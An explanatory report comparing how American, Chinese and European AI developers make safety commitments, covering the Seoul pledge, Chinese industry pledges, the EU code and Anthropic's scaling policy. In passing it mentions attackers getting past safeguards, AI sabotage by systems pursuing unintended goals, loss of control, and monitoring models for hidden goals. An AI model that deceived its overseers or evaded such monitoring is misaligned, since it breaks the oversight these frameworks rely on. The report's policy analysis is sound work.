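# Why safety commitments take different forms among Chinese, European and American AI developers

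## What a safety commitment is and what forms it takes

A safety commitment is a developer's promise about how it will assess, limit or disclose the risks of its AI models. Some developers make these promises voluntarily, and others make them because the law requires it. Commitments range from a signature on a joint statement to a detailed company policy. Most of the debate concerns frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a pledge by sixteen companies, similarly defines it as models or systems that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". This threshold rises as the technology improves, so a model that met it in 2024 may well fall short now.

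A frontier AI developer is a company that trains frontier models itself rather than building products on another company's models. In the United States, the main ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google (mostly through its laboratory Google DeepMind), Meta and xAI. Microsoft, Amazon and the chip maker NVIDIA also train models. Europe has fewer developers. Mistral AI in France is the best known, and Aleph Alpha and Black Forest Labs in Germany are smaller. In China, the most often mentioned are DeepSeek, Alibaba (whose models are called Qwen), Zhipu AI, Moonshot AI, Baidu, Tencent, Huawei and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. In practice, people apply the term to any company that trains large general-purpose models near the frontier, although a strict reading would exclude many of these companies most of the time. The looser use is the sensible one for a comparison between countries.

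### The frontier safety framework

A frontier safety framework is a document in which a developer says how it will test for severe risks and what it will do when a model reaches set levels of danger. American companies made this format familiar. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) counted at least twelve companies with such a framework in November 2025, more than double the number at the start of that year. Nine were American, and none came from China or the European Union. The other three were Naver of South Korea, G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Cohere of Canada.

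The central device is the capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability in a model at which the developer promises stronger safeguards or no release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical example. If a model could meaningfully help novices create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, then the developer will tighten security around it, control access to it and monitor its use in real time. People in the field call such promises "if-then commitments".

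The "then" part is mostly safeguards, which are protective measures against harm from an AI system, such as a filter that blocks questions about how to grow a dangerous virus. Safeguards don't stop every attack, and the risk that remains after a developer has applied them is called residual risk. Bengio and colleagues reported in the 2025 update that skilled attackers with ten attempts could get past then-current safeguards about half the time. A developer with a filter therefore still has to estimate how much damage successful attackers could do and decide whether it can accept that much.

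Under most frameworks, the developer first measures what the model can do without safeguards, then adds them, often has a "red team" attack the result, and analyses the residual risk. Some developers write up this analysis as a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is acceptably safe for a particular use. In 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each put stronger protections on new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help someone make biological weapons. They did not have to show that a model had definitely crossed the threshold for those protections.

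Beyond this shared structure, the frameworks differ considerably, and each company defines "threshold" differently. In the versions that Bengio and colleagues tabulated in February 2026, OpenAI had two levels, High and Critical, and promised to halt development at Critical until its safeguards met the matching standard. Meta promised not to release any model at its High level. NVIDIA scored models from one to five, and a model's score largely determined how senior its approvers had to be. xAI tied its thresholds to scores on public benchmarks. Nearly all the companies covered weapons and cyberattacks, and many covered models that act autonomously, but only a few covered risks such as large-scale discrimination or child sexual exploitation.

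Bengio and colleagues rate the frameworks as the most detailed form of voluntary risk management that AI companies now use, but are much less sure that they work. Unlike companies in aviation and nuclear power, AI developers typically don't put numbers on the risk they will accept. Outsiders have done little to check whether companies keep to their frameworks, partly because no standard audit exists. A company with an elaborate framework has shown that it can write down a procedure, which is weaker evidence of safe conduct than it may look, so ranking countries by who has published one could mislead.

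### The other four formats

While a framework covers a company's future models in general, a **system card** is a report on a specific model's tests, risks and safeguards, published with the model. OpenAI issued one for GPT-5, and Anthropic issued one for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. A system card is more of a disclosure than a promise, but it is often the only place where outsiders can see whether the company followed its framework. Companies first published system cards by custom, but lawmakers have since started to require some of the same information, in California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act.

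In a **joint industry pledge**, many companies sign one text. Examples include the Seoul pledge and the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024), which seventeen Chinese companies signed that December, among them DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu AI and a ByteDance subsidiary. The Chinese pledge's six commitments range from setting up a safety team to testing models before release. Pledges arise from events such as summits or industry campaigns, and a company can sign one without having built a particular model. There is no penalty for breaking them, and the Chinese signatories describe theirs as "industry self-regulation".

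A **filing** differs from other forms in that it is written for an official. Before a provider in China offers a generative AI service to the public, it has to submit the service to the Cyberspace Administration of China, which *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes as the country's most powerful regulator of the internet, data and AI. No model can legally launch without meeting the regulator's standards, according to the China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025). The regulator publishes the names of the services that have passed, but not their filings. A Chinese company may therefore do a lot of testing that outsiders can read almost nothing about.

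The European format falls somewhere in between. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter is for companies whose models pose "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models. Companies that sign it write a framework and a model report. The framework describes the company's general method, including risk tiers and the measures for each, much as an American framework does. But *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) also requires the company to give an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models. The model report covers a single model and must reach the AI Office before that model goes on the market, according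 to the law firm BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

Signing the code is voluntary, but the Commission enforces the Act, which developers must obey whether or not they sign. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission's powers to request information, get access to models and order recalls start on 2 August 2026.

| Format | Who writes it | Who reads it | Public? | What triggers it | Who can enforce it |
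|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier safety framework | The developer | Anyone, but mainly researchers, governments and other developers | Yes | The company's own decision, a pledge or a law; the promises inside take effect when a model reaches a threshold | Nobody outside the company, unless a law such as SB 53 applies |
| System card | The developer | Users, business customers, researchers | Yes | The release of a model | Nobody outside the company, unless a law requires the information |
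| Joint industry pledge | An industry body, or governments together with companies | The public and governments | Yes | A summit or an industry campaign | Nobody |
| Filing | The provider of the service | The Cyberspace Administration of China | No, apart from the names of services that pass | A plan to offer a generative AI service to the Chinese public | The Cyberspace Administration, which can keep the service off the market |
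| Framework and model report under the EU code | The developer that signed | The EU AI Office | Not in full, as a rule | Placing a model with systemic risk on the EU market | The European Commission, under the AI Act |

### Open weights

Whether a company releases its model's weights affects what it can promise in any of these formats. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they determine its answers. A company with a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers and lets people send in questions. With open weights, anyone can download the model and run it without the developer's safeguards. DeepSeek's filters run on its servers and are not included with the weights, so the company turns them off when it tests each model it plans to release openly, as Liu (2026) reports in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*.

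A developer cannot recall a model's weights after releasing them. Many of the measures that an American company promises to take above a threshold (monitoring use, closing accounts, blocking questions) require it to still control the model. A company that wants to release its weights has to rely on safeguards it applies beforehand, such as removing dangerous material from the training data, or withhold the model.

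### One Chinese word for safety and security

Chinese policy documents and company pledges use the word anquan (安全) for both "safety" and "security". In engineering, as *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (Zhao, 2026) explains, safety concerns the harm a system may do to the world around it, and security concerns the harm attackers may do to the system. It is a safety problem when a car's perception software endangers people by performing poorly, even though nothing in it is broken, and a security problem when a hacker gets into that software. Zhao writes that Chinese engineers know this distinction well but have to work it out from context every time. The British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025 to signal a turn towards national security and crime, but the usual Chinese translation doesn't show the change because it uses the same word for "safety"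 and "security".

Anquan is also very common in Chinese AI documents. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026), which compares American, European and Chinese AI documents, counts 196 uses in the Chinese set. Among the leading terms listed there, only "artificial intelligence" is more frequent. Translators sometimes render anquan as "safety" and sometimes as "security". Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* notes that the official English text from a major Communist Party meeting in July 2024 used AI "safety" where translations of some earlier documents used "security". The English version of the industry pledge uses both words together.

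A Chinese company's commitment to anquan can cover protection from hackers, data leaks and forbidden political content as well as catastrophic accidents. The China Media Project warns Western readers against taking the pledge as proof of shared worries, because violations of "core socialist values" come first in the regulator's list of 31 risks. Sheehan and Singer agree that control of political content has driven China's binding rules. But they also point to a non-binding framework published in September 2025 by TC260, the national technical committee for cybersecurity standards, which includes weapons misuse and loss of human control over AI. These two readings are compatible, and readers cannot tell from the word anquan alone which of these dangers a company has in mind.

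### The question

Companies that build fairly similar products make their safety commitments in different kinds of documents. The differences may come from law, business, capability or culture.

Law is the obvious candidate for explaining the differences, since a Chinese provider has to satisfy a regulator before launch, while no statute required American companies to write their first frameworks. The business explanation is that a company that releases its model weights openly can promise less about how it will monitor its models. The capability explanation is that a developer sees little point in detailed thresholds until its models come close to them, and Chinese models have tended to trail the best American ones. The cultural explanation is that people differ in what they consider the danger to be and in whether they expect a company to answer to the public or to the state.

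All four could apply to the same company. A Chinese developer may lack a public framework because no regulator asked for one, because it releases open weights, because its models were too weak to need one, or because it understood anquan to mean something else. The useful cases are those where one of the four changes and the others stay roughly the same, such as when an American company with the same models and business has to write for the AI Office in Brussels.

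## The Seoul commitments of 2024 and China's parallel pledge

On 21 May 2024, the opening day of an AI summit in Seoul, companies from the United States, Europe and China signed the same safety commitment. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, called it "a world first" in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). The commitment is convenient for comparing countries because the signatories agreed to the same text and outsiders can look up what each of them did about it.

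### What the companies promised in Seoul

Each company promised to publish a safety framework on severe risks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to include thresholds at which a severe risk would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately reduced, an explanation of how the company chose them, and examples of situations that would cross them. It also had to describe the safeguards that would keep risks below the thresholds and what the company would do if a model reached one. The companies promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguards could keep its risks below the thresholds.

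This last promise is weaker than it sounds, because each company chooses its own thresholds and can set them so high that it gives up little. The UK and Republic of Korea governments also left open what kind of threshold to use. A company could define one by the model's capabilities, the estimated risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which people use the model, as long as it was possible to check whether the model had crossed it. So the Seoul text doesn't require capability thresholds, even though most people now associate it with them.

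Companies were to take input on their thresholds from "trusted actors", including the government of the country where they are headquartered. They could change their approach if they publicly explained why. They could withhold details if publishing them would increase risk or reveal too much commercial information, but they should still share more with their home government.

### Who signed and who stayed away

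Nine of the sixteen signatories were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. Mistral AI was the only European company and Zhipu AI the only Chinese one. The other five were Cohere from Canada, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates.

Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, reports that the organisers approached other Chinese firms before the summit, and that these firms' absence was "not necessarily due to lack of interest". Singer doesn't report how the firms responded, so any explanation of their absence is partly guesswork.

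The best available guess comes from a pattern that Singer describes in Chinese policy. An idea about governance lasts longer in China if people can trace it to Chinese roots, so Beijing often launches a domestic version before it joins an international one. In 2023 it announced its own Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before it signed the Bletchley Declaration, the statement from the first AI summit, in Britain. The Seoul commitments partly fit this pattern. Chinese companies signed a domestic pledge in December 2024, and two of them, MiniMax and 01.AI, joined the Seoul list on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit, as the regulatory news service MLex (2025) reported. The American companies NVIDIA and Magic joined the same day, which brought the total to twenty. However, Zhipu signed the Seoul commitments before the domestic pledge, and most of the companies behind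 the domestic pledge never joined the Seoul list.

### The Chinese pledge of December 2024

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research academy under China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, drafted the domestic pledge. It published the text through the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a consortium that the same ministry guides. The seventeen signatories included most of the large Chinese developers: Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, Huawei, DeepSeek, Zhipu, MiniMax, 01.AI and ByteDance's cloud subsidiary Volcano Engine. Moonshot AI did not sign. Other signatories, such as the voice-recognition company iFlytek and the state telecoms group China Mobile, are not known mainly for frontier models.

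The ministry's involvement gives the pledge more weight than its voluntary status suggests. Singer notes that working groups of the same alliance drafted a self-discipline pledge in 2019 and 2020 that became a basis for China's binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A Chinese company could reasonably treat the 2024 text as a preview of regulation, while an American company that signed the Seoul text had less reason to do so.

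The table shows the Seoul text alongside an English version of the Chinese pledge. The English version comes from *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024) in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents.

| Subject | Seoul commitments | Chinese pledge |
|---|---|---|
| Teams | Assign roles, responsibilities and enough resources | Name a leader for AI safety and set up specialised teams |
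| Red-teaming | By insiders and outsiders, for "severe and novel threats" | By dedicated experts, before each release or update |
| Data | No clause on training data or user data | Catch tampering with training data; encrypt business and user data and restrict access to it |
| Infrastructure | Protect unreleased model weights against hackers and insiders | Test systems for weaknesses regularly; prepare a response to incidents |
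| Transparency | Publish how the company carries out the commitments, and what its models can and cannot do | Disclose safety measures and the models' abilities, limits and risks |
| Research | Risks to society; better ways to assess and reduce risk | Frontier safety, including AI agents and robots |
| Open-source models | No clause | Take "appropriate safety measures" |
| Thresholds for intolerable risk | Yes | No, only "realistic safety risk baselines" |
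| Promise to halt | Yes | No |
| Duty to publish a framework | Yes, by February 2025 | No |

Singer found "a strong resemblance" between the two texts, with some identical wording, and concluded that the Seoul commitments directly inspired the Chinese pledge. Elmgren, Singer and Guest (2025) went a little further in *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, writing that the Chinese commitments "closely mirror" the Seoul ones. That description is fair for the provisions on teams, testing and transparency, but hard to accept for the pledge as a whole, because it lacks the thresholds and the promise to halt that are central to the Seoul text.

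Even the shared clauses can differ in purpose. Both groups promise red-teaming, but the Seoul signatories promise to look for severe threats, while the Chinese signatories promise to prioritize a model's general understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and its performance in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law. A company could meet the Chinese clause by checking that its model gives reliable medical and legal answers, without ever testing whether it helps someone make a weapon. The Chinese clauses on data and infrastructure are more detailed than anything in the Seoul text. They look like ordinary corporate information security, which fits a document about anquan, a term that covers both safety and security.

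The nearest thing to a threshold in the Chinese pledge is the "safety risk baseline" that each company is to set for itself. The text doesn't state what the baseline should cover or what should happen when a model falls short of it. CAICT's report on AI safety governance in industry, *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), gives some idea of how the drafters think about such limits. Its example of a company with clear bottom lines is Alibaba, whose compliance points cover personal information, content, model security and intellectual property. Its example for frontier risk limits is OpenAI. CAICT evidently knows the American format and recommends something like it to Chinese companies, but had no Chinese example to offer.

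CAICT's one-sentence summary of the Seoul commitments describes them as a promise to develop models responsibly and to complete specified tests before release. It leaves out the thresholds and the promise to halt, perhaps only for brevity. A reader who knew the commitments only from this summary would think that the Chinese companies had promised much the same as the Seoul signatories.

Singer suggests that the drafters avoided red lines (levels of risk or outcomes that a company treats as unacceptable) for economic reasons. The government wanted to show that it was embracing AI after its earlier crackdown on technology companies, and red lines could have looked like overregulation. This is plausible, but a simpler explanation is that the Chinese internet regulator can already keep a service off the market, so the drafters may have seen no need for companies to promise to stop themselves.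 The first explanation would weaken if Beijing became more worried about frontier risks, but the second would not.

### What the Seoul signatories published

METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, keeps a list of the frameworks companies have published. The table follows METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* as it stood in December 2025 and includes the four companies that joined late.

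| Home of the signatory | Published a framework | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, xAI | IBM, Inflection AI |
| China | None | Zhipu AI, MiniMax, 01.AI |
| Europe | None | Mistral AI |
| South Korea | Naver | Samsung Electronics |
| United Arab Emirates | G42 | Technology Innovation Institute |
| Canada | Cohere | None |

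IBM and Samsung are borderline cases. IBM summarised its existing practices without writing a framework for severe risks, and Samsung published one for AI that runs on its devices.

Some of the twelve companies would have had a framework without the Seoul commitments. Companies began publishing frameworks in September 2023, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, and OpenAI told the UK government on the day of the signing that it had adopted its own the year before. Going by the International AI Safety Report's count, most of the others published theirs in 2025, either in the last weeks before the Paris deadline or after it.

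The commitments also required more than publishing a document. The Midas Project (2025), a group that tracked them, reported nine days after the deadline that most of the signatories, including Mistral, Meta and xAI, had not fully met their commitments. METR's list records only whether a framework exists, so it can include Meta and xAI even though the Midas Project judged that they fell short.

Nine of eleven American signatories published a framework, compared with three of the nine from elsewhere. The numbers are small, but Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI were asked for frameworks and agreed, which counts against the explanation that the Chinese frameworks are missing because nobody asked for them. Mistral's absence suggests that the problem isn't specifically Chinese. A lack of capability doesn't fully explain the pattern either, since Cohere, Naver and G42 all wrote frameworks without having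 models at the very top of the field. The American companies could copy a format that some of their closest competitors had already been using for months, which is much easier than starting from scratch.

### Zhipu AI's record

Zhipu has the longest record of any Chinese company under the Seoul commitments. Its chief executive, Zhang Peng, called robust safety measures "imperative" in a statement for the signing. *AI Safety in China* reports that a month later Zhang also mentioned the company's participation to a domestic audience, at a conference in Beijing. In December, Zhipu also signed the Chinese pledge.

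Zhipu has also been fairly open with foreign organisations. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, grades AI companies on safety and sends them a questionnaire. In July 2025 Zhipu returned it, as did OpenAI and xAI, but three other American companies, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, did not, and neither did China's DeepSeek, according to the institute's *Indicator FLI AI Safety Index Survey Engagement* (2025).

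Sources disagree about whether Zhipu kept its main promise, to publish a safety framework. In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute rated Zhipu, under its newer name Z.ai, as having published a framework that it was still putting into practice. METR's list from about the same time includes Zhipu among the companies that had not published one. Elmgren and colleagues agree with METR, and wrote in October 2025 that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the Seoul commitments.

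METR is probably right, since it lists each framework by title and has none for Zhipu, while the institute's rating names no document. METR did not count IBM's summary of its practices as a framework for severe risks, and it may have rejected something similar from Zhipu that the institute accepted. Either way, Zhipu missed the Paris deadline by a wide margin, if it has produced a framework at all.

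### What Chinese companies disclosed in 2025

The Chinese pledge had no deadline, but CAICT followed up on it. In March 2025 it began collecting examples of how companies were carrying out the commitments, and in July it published the results on a website. The site describes 43 practices from 18 companies under the pledge's six headings, including how companies organise their safety teams, set risk baselines, run red-team tests and respond to emergencies.

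This is more follow-up than the Seoul commitments received from the governments behind them, which left the checking mostly to groups like METR and the Midas Project. But the disclosures reveal little. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) calls them "relatively generic" and notes that they don't describe any single company's practices in detail. They show outsiders that Chinese companies do red-teaming, but not what a given company tested its latest model for or what it found. Even a vague frontier safety framework at least ties its promises to a named company, which others can hold to them.

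CAICT seems aware of the problem. Its 2026 report recommends sandbox trials and work with third parties to make sure that companies' disclosures are true and have practical effect. For now, the 43 practices are still the companies' own descriptions.

By the time the website opened, five more companies had signed the pledge, bringing the total to 22. They were the phone makers Honor and Vivo, the cybersecurity companies Sangfor and Qi An-Xin, and the telecoms equipment maker ZTE. None of them is a major developer of frontier models.

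### The 2025 version and the dispute over DeepSeek

On 26 July 2025, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, CAICT and several other research bodies presented a revised text under a new name, the *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (*中国人工智能安全承诺框架*, 2025). It carries the name of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of Chinese research institutions that started in February 2025 as the country's counterpart to other governments' AI safety institutes.

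The first five commitments stayed the same. The sixth, on research, now includes a promise to assess how people could misuse AI in "frontier fields" and to prevent misuse in high-risk situations, but it doesn't specify which fields or situations. It no longer mentions agents or robots. A new seventh commitment covers public education about AI and international cooperation, including the exchange of experience in assessing risks.

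The revised text still has no thresholds for intolerable risk, no promise to halt and no duty to publish a framework. The vagueness is a little surprising, because the people involved were specific elsewhere. Concordia AI reports that CAICT's head, Yu Xiaohui, warned at the same session that advanced AI could help people misuse chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. CnAISDA's founding document calls for "early warning thresholds" for AI systems that could cause a catastrophe. Chinese experts were evidently willing to discuss thresholds in general, but did not write them into a text meant for companies.

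Elmgren and colleagues wrote that DeepSeek and some other important companies were "conspicuously absent" from this second round of commitments. That would be a notable retreat for DeepSeek, which had signed the first pledge and had since become China's most famous AI company. Another account holds that the 2025 text was only the industry alliance's plan for follow-up work, not a second round of commitments, and that DeepSeek had just disclosed how it was carrying out the original pledge.

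Neither account fits the document well. It is more than a work plan, because it consists of commitments in the same form as those of 2024, and the members of CnAISDA, who wrote it, promise to treat them as a "code of conduct". But Elmgren and colleagues themselves describe CnAISDA as a coalition of existing institutions, such as Tsinghua University and CAICT. The text does not list any companies that signed it. The accompanying announcement mentions only that CAICT will work with "signatory companies" (签署企业) to put the framework into practice, which suggests that CAICT carried over the signatories of the first pledge. CAICT also reports 22 signatories for the 2024 pledge but gives no separate number for the 2025 text.

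On this evidence, DeepSeek did not refuse to sign anything. Alibaba and Tencent were also absent from the 2025 text, and Concordia AI describes the five new companies as joining the original seventeen and does not mention any company leaving.

It is harder to tell whether DeepSeek took part in the July disclosures. Eighteen of the 22 signatories did, but CAICT's report doesn't name them, so DeepSeek could be among the four that disclosed nothing. If so, it would be fair to criticize the company for that, but Elmgren and colleagues made a different criticism.

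## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and the American threshold format

When American companies signed the Seoul commitments, some of them already had a framework that the others could copy. Anthropic published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023 and has revised it eight times since. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026. It is a good example of how capability thresholds work in practice, because in November Anthropic announced that it had reached one.

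### How a capability threshold works

A company first chooses which threats to cover. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy has thresholds for four threats: help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, help with new kinds, sabotage by AI systems that pursue goals nobody intended, and the automation of research. Anthropic leaves less extreme harms to other policies.

Anthropic then describes what a model must be able to do for the threat to become serious, which is more than repeat textbook chemistry. For known weapons, the threshold is a model that significantly helps people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. For new weapons, it is a model that can do the work of one of the few hundred specialists a well-funded team would otherwise need.

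Anthropic used to name the tests for its models in advance, but since 2024 it has required its staff to argue from the available evidence, because fixed tests went out of date. Testers also have to get the model to perform at its best, or it will look safer than it is. In a review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic admitted that some tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers.

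Outside evaluators sometimes test models too. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, METR (2026) looked at the model's scores on 212 benchmarks, sent the company a questionnaire and interviewed an employee. METR also had ten working days to run a few tests of its own, including one on open-ended research, but most of its evidence came from Anthropic.

The company also links each threshold to safeguards. For known weapons, Anthropic promises to maintain its ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) safeguards. These include AI classifiers that screen questions and answers, rewards for people who find ways around the classifiers, and security against theft of the model's weights. For new weapons, Anthropic promises protections that are at least as strong and cover more kinds of use.

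Anthropic's staff write a Risk Report every three to six months, and the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" decide whether its reasoning is good enough and whether to go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of independent trustees who elect part of the board. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models are dangerous anyway, the board and the Trust must approve the report.

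### What Anthropic changed after 2023

Under the first version, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by the research organisation GovAI. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy" dangerous models without such safeguards. Version 3.0, the February 2026 rewrite, dropped this as a general promise.

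| | First version (September 2023) | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning of "AI Safety Level" | A class of models and the safeguards for it | A set of safeguards | A set of safeguards on existing models |
| If safeguards are not ready | Pause development and deployment | Do not train or deploy the model | Delay in certain situations, which depend on competitors |
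| Thresholds for AI research | None | Two: automating entry-level research, and dramatically speeding up AI progress | One, which Anthropic can meet in two ways |
| Regular assessment | Every three months | Every six months, or sooner after a large increase in computing power | A Risk Report every three to six months |

Anthropic justifies the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that if one careful company stops while others carry on, the least careful companies set the pace and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic therefore now separates what it plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The industry recommendations are much stricter, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". At the highest thresholds, they include security that could stop even well-resourced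 attackers from stealing a model.

The policy still contains some promises to delay. If Anthropic has or will soon have a model that crosses the AI research threshold, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If all competitors with such models have strong safety measures, it will delay as needed to match them. Neither promise applies if several companies have similarly capable models and one of them is careless. Anthropic was worried about this situation when it rewrote the policy, but this is also when a promise to stop would matter most.

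### The AI research threshold, from test to decision

Automated AI research could make every other threat arrive sooner, which is why Anthropic has a threshold for it. The company will consider it met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at up to about five times the cost. It will also consider it met if there is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which has several conditions:

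1. Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at double the normal pace. The comparison is both with the pace it would expect without much help from AI and with the fastest pace it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.
2. It is plausible that automation explains a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or more computing power.
3. If the trend continues, even greater acceleration seems likely.

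Doubling here means making two years of normal progress in one. Anthropic gives an example in which computing power and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold in a normal year, for a combined improvement of 3 × 3 = 9 times. Two such years give 9 × 9 = 81, so the doubled pace is 81-fold a year, not 18-fold. Doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough, because twice as much research doesn't necessarily produce twice as much progress.

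The July revision also ruled out measuring the speedup against how fast progress would have been without AI. If progress would have slowed by half without AI tools, but the tools kept it steady, it would be twice as fast as without them. Anthropic would still not count the threshold as met, because progress would not have sped up relative to its earlier trend.

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, relying partly on a survey of its own staff. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and found that the survey had too few respondents and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of evidence that came out after the model's release.

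By August it was much less clear whether Anthropic had met the threshold. Anthropic concluded in its next report that it had not, though it was "less confident in this assessment" than before, as the technology news site SiliconANGLE reported. It estimated publicly that AI had sped up progress by less than a factor of two. METR calculated from the unredacted report that Anthropic's figures implied a factor of 1.97, according to the newsletter article *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it "plausible" that Anthropic's models of mid-July had already crossed the threshold, but agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at Anthropic and METR leaned towards "not yet".

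On the same day, 5 November, METR published a broader study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's researchers spent about eleven weeks going through internal data and interviewing staff, according to Chan and Huamani (2026) in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI probably caused most of the speed-up. The plausible range was about 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. That range is too wide to settle whether Anthropic had passed a twofold threshold, though Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thought that it had.

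Anthropic's decision came within a week. On 9 November it released Claude Mythos 5.2 and judged in the system card that the model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". On 10 November it stated in an amended prospectus for its stock market listing that the company had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had seen in current ones. Zinner points out that the two statements are compatible, since the first is about a single model and the second is about where the company's research is heading.

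It makes sense to let expectations count, because benchmarks show faster progress only after the research behind it is finished, and a company that waited for proof would react late. But outsiders can hardly check a forecast, and readers have to take this conclusion largely on trust. Anthropic didn't say which future models it meant or how much acceleration it expected from them. It also made METR redact most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that the details could help other developers move faster.

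Crossing this threshold doesn't by itself require Anthropic to stop anything. The company's plan is to:

- carry out ambitious research projects on security;
- log all critical AI development work and have AI search the logs for suspicious behaviour by people or models;
- test its models systematically for hidden goals;
- get better at finding holes in its own safeguards than the outsiders it pays to look for them;
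- report on all of this, subject to outside review.

Some of the work was already under way or finished by then. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* lists the goal of outdoing the outsiders at getting past its filters for chemical and biological weapons as completed on 6 October, almost three months early. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on 30 November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models, but the plan for this threshold includes no such pause.

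The decision also exposed a gap in the policy. Anthropic must get an outside review whenever a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a model that crosses the AI research threshold. But in November it declared the threshold met without saying that any existing model had crossed it. On a strict reading, the review requirement may therefore not have taken effect, although Anthropic has been inviting reviewers anyway.

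### How OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI differ

The other large American developers set different thresholds. The table compares OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025), Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025), Meta's Frontier AI Framework (February 2025) and xAI's Risk Management Framework (August 2025). Companies revise these documents often, so the details apply to those versions.

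| Company | Main risks covered | How it words a threshold | What happens when a model crosses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | "High" if the model could amplify existing routes to severe harm, "Critical" if it could open up new ones | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development as well |
| Google DeepMind | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, AI research, loss of control | "Critical capability levels", each describing an ability that could cause severe harm without safeguards | A safety case that a company body must approve before release, and tighter security for the weights |
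| Meta | Cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons | By how far the model helps someone carry out a specific catastrophic scenario | High: no release until safeguards lower the risk. Critical: stop development |
| xAI | Malicious use, loss of control | By scores, such as answering fewer than 1 in 20 forbidden questions about weapons | The company should not deploy the model until its score is good enough |

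xAI's version is the odd one out. The other three companies first ask what a model could do and then whether their safeguards are good enough. xAI's limit on forbidden questions measures how the model behaves with its safeguards on, so a very dangerous model with a good filter would pass. This has the advantage that anyone with the same questions can repeat the test. The disadvantage is that the score says little about what would happen if someone stole the weights and removed the filter.

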